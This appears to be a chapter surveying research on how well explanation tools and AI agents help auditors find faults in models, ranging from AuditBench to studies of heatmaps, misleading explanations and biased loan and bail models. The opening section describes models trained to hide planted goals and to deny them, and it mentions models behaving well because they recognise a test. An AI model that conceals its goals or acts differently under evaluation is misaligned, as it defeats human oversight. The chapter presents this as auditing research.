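Auditing games can also show whether a tool helps, by comparing auditors who have it with auditors who don't. People are awkward subjects for this, because nobody can play the same game again once they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are few experts to recruit. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed using agents instead, since researchers can start any number of them from exactly the same point. It tested three:

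- An investigator tried to uncover a model's secret goal, and succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on its first idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.
- A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A third held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but left a person many transcripts to review.

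Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test, so those figures may be too high for other games.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made far more games in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of a language model, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent then tried to identify each behaviour by chatting with the model, either without other tools or with one of 12 additional ones. It made 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool option, which comes to more than 11,000 audits, far too many for human experts to carry out.

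| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Behaviour identified | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Opening words for the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% | −4.6 |
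| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts at once. Without it, the three techniques brought no improvement. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw-text prompts without a helper, the agent never used them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit.

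The summaries seemed to discourage independent checks, as ready-made explanation plots did. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them. Results also varied by behavior, which the average does not show. With the summaries, agents more often recognized models that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but less often recognized models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). The Petri runs used default instructions that mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so better-chosen instructions might have produced more useful summaries.

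The scoring was generous, because each agent made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

### How much an explanation could have helped

A tool that adds only five percentage points may be a poor one, or there may have been little left to gain. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) separate these possibilities by treating an explanation as information for a decision. The researcher first lists the possible facts and actions and assigns a score to each combination. In an audit, the model is faulty or sound, the auditor rejects or approves it, and a correct verdict might score 1 and a wrong one 0.

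Suppose half the models are faulty. Always giving the same verdict would score 0.50 on average. An ideal auditor who made perfect use of the available evidence would score 0.90. Real auditors score 0.60 without the explanation and 0.65 with it. The three measures are then:

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | Ideal use of the evidence with no evidence | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
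| Human-complementary value | Ideal use of the evidence with what people's unaided verdicts already convey | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Behavioural value | People with the explanation and people without it | 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 |

The explanation produced a sixth of the improvement still possible. If unaided auditors had already scored 0.89, even the best explanation could have added only 0.01, and there would have been little reason to run a study of explanations.

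In this framework, the ideal auditor gains nothing from an explanation. Software computes the explanation from the model's input and output, which the ideal auditor already has, so it adds no information about the case. Explanations can help people only because people don't extract everything from the evidence themselves.

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered most to an AI classifier raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely, so much of the benefit may not have come from the explanation's content. An audit experiment that compares a tool only with no tool could likewise overstate how much the tool's information helps, so it should also include a dummy version.

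They also ran a small audit to judge whether a model had trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but giving the auditor three features improved accuracy by only 2 points, and giving it five improved accuracy by 4. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human auditor, so the figures don't show how much people would gain.

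### From planted faults to natural ones

Nearly all of these results come from faults that researchers planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In its method, an agent reads a model's answers to ordinary prompts, looks for something unexpected, and then edits the prompt to find the cause.

For example, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

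Such experiments can be used to score explanations. A second agent sees the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour. The researchers count an edit as changing the behaviour if it shifts how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift is at most 15. They exclude edits with shifts in between. An explanation is useful if the agent predicts better with it than with the exchange alone.

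Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's internal activity: sparse autoencoders and two kinds of language model that describe the activity in words. All three had helped agents in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. The researchers tried agents from three companies and had a stronger model tune the prompts and settings overnight, but the tools still didn't help.

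They suggest that the difference arises because training a model on one narrow fault leaves traces unrelated to the current conversation. If "submarine" shows up in the model's internal activity during a chat about gardening, the auditor has a strong clue. With a natural fault, the cause is usually something already in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". The tools generally picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

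The test is limited because anyone who can query the model can run the edit instead of predicting its effect. Auditors want these tools most when no such experiment is possible, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. Failure to predict an edit's effect suggests that the tools will also fail in these harder cases, but doesn't prove it.

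A planted fault can be easy or hard to find, depending on how researchers plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used several training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One tool that reads a model's internal activity identified the quirk 41% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. When the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise, the tool identified it about 11% of the time.

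The agents in *AuditBench* identified 51% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Researchers rarely check how realistic their planted faults are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares four earlier projects. All four measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether training had damaged the model's general chat ability or made its internal activity look unnatural.

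Success rates on planted faults are therefore probably too optimistic, especially for tools that read a model's internal activity. Agents also find behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic credits its conversation agent with several findings about Claude 4, including a tendency towards what it called "spiritual bliss". But nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so a hit rate can't be calculated from these findings.

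### From simulated readers to human ones

Researchers also use language models to simulate the people who read explanations. This can work well on simple tasks. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini read descriptions of features inside a model and predicted when each feature would be active. Their predictions matched 97.3% of the time, although the scores calculated from those predictions correlated less closely, at 0.74.

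A simulated reader can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's answers, including its mistakes. The classifier had got half the test cases wrong, so always giving the correct answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, the simulated readers scored above 0.7 before seeing any explanation or example. They were mostly solving the task themselves and happened to make many of the same mistakes. For the class "dentist", one method produced a concept about professors and scholarship and another produced one about teeth and dentistry, yet their average scores were identical on the set of cases that included dentists.

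Hiding the names of the classes didn't solve the problem, because readers could then score well with an explanation that only revealed the names. Poché and colleagues recommend always including such an explanation for comparison and using several different language models as readers.

The same kind of explanation can help simulated readers much more than it helps people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its own explanation of an earlier answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. When two language models did the same task on a larger set of questions, accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger model and about 31 for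 the weaker. On the questions that people had also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

A researcher who had tested the explanations only on language models would have concluded that they were very helpful, and would have missed the rise in people's confidence. *ConSim* (2025), the method that Poché and colleagues re-examined, presents simulated readers as an approximation that can help justify a human study but not replace one. Simulated readers could mislead even in that role, because a tool that agents can't use might still help people. Anthropic's agents sometimes failed where a person wouldn't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation.

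## Whether auditors find faults they were not told to look for

In many experiments on auditing tools, participants get a hint about the fault. Wang and colleagues asked annotators how much each prediction depended on racial bias, and Kaur and colleagues, in their census exercise, asked data scientists questions that pointed to the features with problems. In a real audit, there may be no hint, because nobody knows whether the model has a fault or what it might be.

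Suppose a model detects arthritis in knee X-rays partly by looking for one hospital's tag in the corner of the image. An auditor who suspects the tag can test it without an explanation tool, by pasting it onto 100 X-rays of healthy knees and counting how many diagnoses change. An auditor who has never thought of the tag has to come across it in the images they happen to examine. If 2% of the images have the tag and the auditor reads explanations for 20 random ones, there is about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them has it. With 100 explanations, the chance is still 13%. Even when a tagged image comes up, the auditor has to notice the tag and realise that it matters.

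### Models that rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters whether auditors know which fault to look for. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays (to judge bone maturity), knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they gave one class a spurious signal, a pattern that predicts the label but has no connection to the task. For the hand X-rays, they gave the images of children before puberty a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

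They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They took images that a model did not assign to the altered class, added the signal, and calculated the share that it now did assign to that class:

spurious score = P(model predicts the class with the signal added | it predicted another class without it)

A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85. It counted as sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

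With both kinds of model available, the researchers could compare their explanations. For heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most, they used a standard measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. SmoothGrad, one of the four heatmap methods they tested, had these results on the hand X-rays:

| Question | Heatmaps compared | Better result | Tag | Blur |
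|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap show a known signal? | Faulty model on images with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal alone | High | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Would an auditor who doesn't know the signal see a difference? | Faulty and sound models, on images without the signal | Low | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Could the heatmap cause a false alarm? | Faulty and sound models, on images with the signal | Low | 0.55 | 0.49 |

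SmoothGrad highlighted the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur, even when the researchers chose images that contained it. False alarms can also mislead auditors who know what to look for. On tagged images, the normal model's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.53 to the ideal map of the tag, not far below the faulty model's 0.66. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a model that ignored it.

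The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert an auditor to the tag. But a similarity of 0.39 is weak by their own rule, so the two models' heatmaps did look different. That difference may still not help an auditor, who usually has no sound model to compare with the faulty one.

### Three kinds of explanation in people's hands

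Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, using three methods that require different choices from the auditor.

SmoothGrad measures how much the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A single set of these measurements tends to be noisy, so the method makes 50 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the measurements. The auditor chooses which images to explain.

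With concept activation, or TCAV, the auditor chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", and collects images that contain it. The software records the model's internal activity for these images and for others without the concept, then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier gives a direction in that activity that corresponds to the concept. For each image in a class, the software checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would.

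A TCAV score for "tag" can therefore expose a model that relies on the tag, but only if the auditor thinks to test it. Adebayo and colleagues tested concepts that a radiologist would consider, such as the wrist and finger joints, and found no significant difference between the faulty and sound models. They also tried software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments. The software isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

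The third method ranks the training images by their influence on one prediction. It estimates how the model's error on a test image t would change if training image i had slightly more weight:

influence(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

ℓ is the model's error on an image, ∇ℓ shows how that error changes as the model's parameters change, and H describes the curvature of the average error over the training data. If the auditor picks a tagged image, a faulty model's most influential training images will tend to have tags too. The auditor still has to pick a tagged image and notice what the others have in common. A popular quality check can also mislead them. It measures how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, and this share rose when the model was faulty.

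In the user study, participants judged a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants saw one of the three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
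|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No uninformed group gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint of 3, so Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led these participants to reject it conclusively. Among informed participants, only those using TCAV did.

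The ratings in the table favor explanations slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Uninformed people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4, and those who saw any kind of explanation gave it a 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model still got a 4, so people were somewhat warier of the faulty one without any hint. That might be enough to prompt a second look. But the ratings are erratic. Informed people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one, so it is risky to read much into a one-point difference.

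The participants included 30 machine-learning researchers and 52 people with no familiarity with the field, so the medians don't show how well professional auditors would do. No 2025 or 2026 replication of the study is known.

### Evidence that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues suggest in the subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that some of these explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. They tested a trained classifier in place of human auditors, so their claim does not directly contradict Adebayo and colleagues, despite the subtitle.

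They first trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. The faulty ones relied on a small square, a stripe or noise added to the images. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 faulty and 70 sound models, then classified the remaining 60 as faulty or sound. Its accuracy on those 60 is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would score 0.5.

On one dataset of coloured 3D shapes, the classifier scored between 0.987 and 1.00 with heatmaps. It did almost as well on images from unaffected classes with no added signal, in which a person would see nothing obviously wrong. Reliance on a spurious signal evidently changes a model's explanations even for images that lack the signal. On a simpler dataset of 2D shapes, the classifier scored between 0.72 and 0.83 with heatmaps.

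However, the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same fault it had to detect, and an auditor with 70 examples of a fault already knows about it. The method might help a company screen new models for a list of known faults, but nobody has shown that it works on faults that aren't on the list.

Cardozo and colleagues also show that a high score on the similarity measures can mean very little. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known signals, and perfect heatmaps scored 1. This weakens Adebayo and colleagues' comparisons of heatmaps but not their results with people. Those results fit well with the idea that explanations contain evidence that people can't make out.

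### Looking at examples without an explanation

An auditor can also skip the explanations and study a large number of predictions. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) created the *Two4Two* dataset to test how much people discover this way. Its images show two abstract animals built from eight blocks, one with a pair of legs pointing inwards and the other with the pair pointing outwards. The researchers can make any other attribute, such as colour, help predict the animal too. People have no prior knowledge of these animals to reason from.

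Thirty people looked at a grid of images sorted by the model's score and judged which patterns the model used. Most (83%) recognised that it used the animal's legs, but only 43% found a bias involving colour and 47% found one involving the animal's rotation.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, then compared the grid with two kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals show an animal changing step by step as the model's answer moves from one class to the other. Automatically discovered concepts highlight image regions that produce similar activity inside the model. Each of 192 participants used one display and classified five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model. Leg position, colour and block shape were relevant, while background and posture were not. Averaging the results for each kind of attribute gives hit and false-alarm rates:

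| Display | Relevant attributes recognised | Irrelevant attributes called relevant | Colour bias found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image grid | 79% | 17% | 59% |
| Counterfactuals | 91% | 25% | 82% |
| Discovered concepts | 37% | 75% | 32% |

Overall accuracy was 80.8% with the grid and 84.5% with counterfactuals, a difference that chance could explain. The counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but led to more false alarms. The software that generated them also changed the background very slightly, and 12 people took this as a sign that the background mattered. People using the discovered concepts did worse than guessing. The concepts highlighted regions of the image, and a highlighted region can't show whether the model relies on an animal's colour or its shape.

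Many people also expected a bias to have no exceptions. One participant using the grid decided that colour was irrelevant because both animals came in both colours. The colour only made one animal more likely than the other. Many real biases are also tendencies rather than strict rules, and most people who reasoned this way missed the bias.

These experiments probably overstate how often people would discover an unknown fault. The researchers named the attributes, so participants didn't have to think of colour themselves. They also excluded people who failed a comprehension test twice, and 48 more whose written answers suggested that they hadn't understood the task or taken it seriously.

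Sixt and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they would deploy the model, because people in their pilot studies approved models they knew were biased. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, a rating of 3 could likewise have come from someone who had found the spurious signal and didn't mind it.

People have also found real faults from plain outputs. Sixt and colleagues mention Twitter's image-cropping software, whose users discovered from the cropped pictures that it favoured white people over people of colour. But millions of people were in effect testing it every day, and an auditor has to find such a fault before release.

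### Bias through a feature that looks harmless

Auditors can overlook a proxy feature even when they are looking directly at it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), with 350 people and a model that predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time. They added a made-up gender to real loan records and trained the model to favour men. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

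Participants first judged ten applicants with the model's help, and nobody mentioned fairness to them. Some also saw a chart of how each feature had affected the prediction. They then answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether the system was fair across genders. After the survey, the researchers told them that the model was biased against women, and told some of the people with the university version which universities were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

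| Comparison | Recognising unfairness | Women's approval rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Charts added, model uses gender | Improved | Fell |
| Charts added, model uses university | No clear change | Fell |
| Bias and university link disclosed, no charts | Improved | No clear change |
| Bias and university link disclosed, with charts | Improved | Rose |
| Charts and both disclosures, compared with none of them | Improved | No clear change |

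The charts helped people notice the bias when "gender" appeared in them, but not when the bias operated through "university", even though the survey question had mentioned gender. Some participants invented a reason for what the chart showed. One wrote about an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

Telling people only that the model was biased had no measurable effect unless they also had charts. In the university version, people without charts recognised the unfairness only once they knew which universities were linked to women, and even then their decisions didn't become clearly fairer. With charts, the disclosures led to fairer decisions, but the improvement roughly offset the harm the charts had done (last row of the table). Even full information didn't persuade everyone. One participant thought that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably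 has a good reason to".

The participants had little chance of discovering the bias from the decisions themselves. Each saw five women and five men, and the model approved two of the women and three of the men. Nobody could tell that difference from chance, and people with the university version didn't see the applicants' gender. All the participants were also judging loan applicants rather than the model. An auditor with the full records would have a much easier task if they thought to compare men and women.

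### Faults behind correct predictions

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), 18 machine-learning practitioners each had an hour to decide whether a classifier of ten bird species was ready to use. They could investigate whatever they wanted, which makes the task closer to a real audit. They had heatmaps, written lists of the features the model used, a search function, and a table of which species it confused with which.

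The researchers had planted several faults by choosing which photographs to train the model on. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker included a cactus, and no photograph of another species did, so the model relied on the cactus. This caused visible errors when a woodpecker sat somewhere else, but when the woodpecker was pictured with a cactus, the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason, as the wolf classifier did with snow.

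Participants identified 3.5 faults on average, each with a suitable repair, but this figure reflects help from the researchers, who discussed four specific failures with every participant after letting them explore. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how many faults people would have found from the photographs and error rates alone.

Most participants started from the table of errors and investigated the species that the model confused. They generally didn't consider that a correct prediction might rest on an irrelevant feature until the researchers nudged them. Some assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified photograph was a sensible feature.

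Some people found such faults without being prompted. A few noticed an odd heatmap while investigating something else. Others read the list of features for the whole model, which five participants used to spot problems such as "cactus" and "water" quickly. The list covered every class, so they didn't need to pick the right photograph first. However, it relied on crowd workers who had already looked at the heatmaps and named the highlighted features.

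### What each approach offers against unknown faults

Those five practitioners, and the uninformed participants who became warier of the faulty dog classifier, provide some evidence that explanations help auditors find unexpected faults. The evidence is strongest for displays that cover the whole model, since an auditor who reads explanations one at a time must happen to choose an input that reveals the fault. But a display can show only features for which it has a name or a shape. The background blur had neither, and heatmaps barely showed it. The auditor must also recognize that the feature is odd, which several data scientists failed to do when they saw the spike at age 38 in the census plots.

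Nearly all of this evidence fits the critics' milder claim, that the tools help less than their users believe. One of Balayn and colleagues' participants decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour, looked for confirmation in other species, and stopped searching for other faults. The stronger claim, that tools make auditors worse, has mixed support. Goyal and colleagues' charts made decisions less fair. But in Adebayo and colleagues' study, people who had not been told about the fault rated the faulty model lower with explanations than without.

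By measuring outcomes, an auditor can find bias without knowing which proxy causes it. Comparing approval rates for a few hundred men and women, for example, would reveal the bias in Goyal and colleagues' loan model, which worked through women's colleges. But the auditor has to choose which groups to compare, and few people would think to compare X-rays with and without a hospital tag. Slice discovery software searches for groups of inputs on which a model does badly. People then have to work out what the inputs in each group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested this step and found that different users formed different hypotheses about the same group. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. If the spurious signal is in all the test data, there may be no group with poor results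 to find.

Automated audits can try far more ideas than a person can. The agents in *AuditBench* identified some planted behaviours without knowing which ones to look for. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a similar method, which extracts the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, has language models describe them, and looks for recurring descriptions. This revealed, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy, a tool that sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups that may reflect different strategies. SpRAy had trouble with complex features, and with datasets in which nearly every image had the usual link between the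 spurious signal and the label.

Software that suggests possible faults can be useful even if it is often wrong, because testing a suspected fault takes much less work than finding an unsuspected one. For example, if a report on an applause detector lists laughter as a possible cause of errors, an auditor can add laughter to a hundred recordings without applause and count how many the model now gets wrong.

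## How misleading explanations change auditors' judgments

An explanation that makes a faulty model look sound does more harm than one that suggests a nonexistent fault. An auditor can usually discover a false alarm with a quick test, but an auditor who sees nothing wrong has little reason to test anything.

Suppose a lender's model refuses women because of their sex. An explanation can hide this in three ways:

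- It can be false. A written explanation might state that the applicant's sex played no part in the decision.
- It can match the model's outputs but not its reasons. A short rule about occupations might predict every decision correctly, because the men and women in the data do different jobs.
- It can be true but irrelevant. A display might correctly report the model's accuracy, the size of its training data and the applicant's working hours, none of which shows how the model treats women.

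An auditor who checks the facts could catch the false statement but would find nothing wrong with the irrelevant display. The rule about occupations would even pass a fidelity test, the usual test of an explanation's quality.

### Why perfect fidelity isn't enough

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves that an explanation can predict every output of a model and still leave out the feature the model uses. The proof requires only two perfectly correlated features.

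Suppose a lender's model refuses loans to every member of a protected group and approves everyone else. In the data, all 300 members of the group live in district 7, and none of the other 700 people do. The explanation is a rule that mentions only the district, which the lender is allowed to consider.

| Lives in district 7 | Belongs to the group | People in the data | Model's decision | Rule's prediction |
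|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 700 | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 300 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0 | Approve | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 0 | Refuse | Approve |

The rule is right for all 1,000 people, so its fidelity is 100%. It is wrong only for people who aren't in the data. A model that did use the district would get the same rule and the same score, so the auditor can't use fidelity to determine which model the lender has.

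An auditor who can query the model can test district and group membership separately. Changing only the district on an application doesn't affect the decision, but changing only the group membership reverses it. This test doesn't work if the model has no input for group membership and infers it from other features. The auditor would still discover that the model refuses the whole group by comparing approval rates between groups.

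Real features rarely match perfectly, which helps the auditor. Suppose ten outsiders have moved into district 7 and ten members of the group have moved out. Fidelity drops only to 98%, but all the evidence is in the other 2% of cases, where the model approved the ten newcomers and refused the ten who left. Reading the cases where a model and its explanation disagree is therefore worthwhile, even when there are few of them. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than on an experiment with auditors.

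### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations mislead people. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how judges decide on bail, which facts about a defendant a model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted the model to exclude race and gender and to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

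The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
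|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% is too large for that. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. They had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but they evidently still assumed that the model didn't use a feature if the explanation left it out.

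The students looked for prohibited features, as a fairness auditor should, and rejected the model almost every time those features were listed. They went wrong only because the listed features did not match the ones the model used.

The other six students used an interactive version, which let them ask for further explanations, such as how the model's predictions differed by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. With so few people, the true rate of trust could be from below 1% to 64%, but even the top of that range is lower than the rates for the two explanations without race and gender. An auditor who receives an explanation that doesn't mention race should ask for one that does. This works only if the tool answers honestly and the auditor knows which feature to ask about.

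### Accurate information that doesn't help

The misleading explanations in the bail experiment misrepresented the model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) instead tested displays in which every statement was correct. "Trust junk" means parts of a display that raise people's trust without giving them useful information about the model.

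The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass, then answered questions about the model. The smallest of the three displays showed the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note about who had developed the model. The medium one added accuracy statistics. The largest also showed how the candidate compared with others on each feature and gave short profiles of three similar candidates.

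People who saw the largest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. The model was identical in all three conditions, but ratings of it differed:

| Display | Participants | Trust score | Fair across race (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 28 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Medium | 27 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
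| Largest | 28 | 25.3 | 4.8 |

The trust scores differed significantly only between the smallest and largest displays. Of the four questions about fairness, only the one about race produced a significant difference. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and overall ethics also tended to be more favourable with more information, but those differences could be due to chance.

In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people with the smallest display mentioned a problem with race or gender, and eight said that important information was missing. Both shares were larger than in either of the other groups. The smallest display therefore left more people suspicious, but no one in any group fully worked out what the model was doing, and only three of the 83 came close.

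The model was right 93.7% of the time, but passing everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, because nearly all candidates pass. The two approaches differ only in how they treat Black men, so the 1.1-point gap means that more of the Black men in the data passed than failed, by about 220 for every 20,000 candidates overall. The model was therefore wrong about most of the people it failed. An auditor can find this problem by comparing a model's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer, and by counting how many people in each group pass.

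The experiment doesn't show which parts of the largest display caused the effect, since it added several at once. Participants were also predicting exam results rather than auditing, and eight candidates are too few to reveal much of a pattern. But the result agrees with Kaufman and colleagues' finding that adding detail and clutter to a display of their biased loan model made people trust the model more.

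### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Explanations can also mislead unintentionally. An explanation may describe a model well for most people and badly for one group, and the average fidelity won't show this.

Suppose a model approves 40% of 800 men and 20% of 200 women. A simplified explanation correctly predicts the model's decision for every man, but wrongly predicts approval for 30 of the women the model refused. Its fidelity is 100% for men, 85% for women and 97% overall. Despite this high overall fidelity, the explanation puts the approval rate for women at 35%, which shrinks the apparent gap between men and women from 20 percentage points to 5.

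Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved that this relationship holds in general:

(gap in the explanation) − (gap in the model) = (average error for men) − (average error for women)

An error counts as +1 if the explanation predicts approval and the model refuses, and −1 the other way round. In the example, both sides equal −0.15. Equal fidelity for both groups doesn't guarantee that the explanation reflects the model's approval rates accurately, because the errors can go in opposite directions. An explanation could be right for 90% of men and 90% of women, but wrongly predict approval for the remaining women and refusal for the remaining men. The safest check is to calculate the approval rates from the model's decisions and compare them with the rates the explanation implies.

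Balagopalan and colleagues measured these gaps on four datasets. The largest arose when LIME explained a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar. LIME's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below average. On census data, its fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and was 6.9 points below average for the worse-served group. These figures imply that this group made up about two-thirds of the records, which in this dataset means men. An auditor who checks only the smallest group could miss the problem. On the other two datasets, LIME's gaps were under 3 points.

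SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its scores always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to make an explanation readable. Retraining the explanations to do better on poorly served cases reduced some gaps but didn't remove them.

It is less certain that these gaps lead people to make worse decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer using figures from earlier experiments on a different task. In the simulation, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between the officer's accuracy for men and for women. The advice to check fidelity separately for each group is therefore based on good measurements of the explanations, but it assumes that fidelity gaps affect real people's decisions.

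### Plots that average too much

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To find the value for age 30, the software sets everyone's age to 30, leaves their other features unchanged and averages the model's outputs:

PD(30) = (1/n) Σ f(age = 30, other features of person i)

It then does the same for every other age. This produces a single line that covers the whole model, so it seems to avoid the danger of generalising from one case.

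But the average can hide opposite effects. Suppose a hiring model gives men a 40% chance of an interview at age 30 and a 60% chance at age 60, while women's chances fall from 60% to 40%. With equal numbers of men and women, the average is 50% at both ages, so the plot is flat. An auditor could conclude that the model ignores age, even though it penalises older women.

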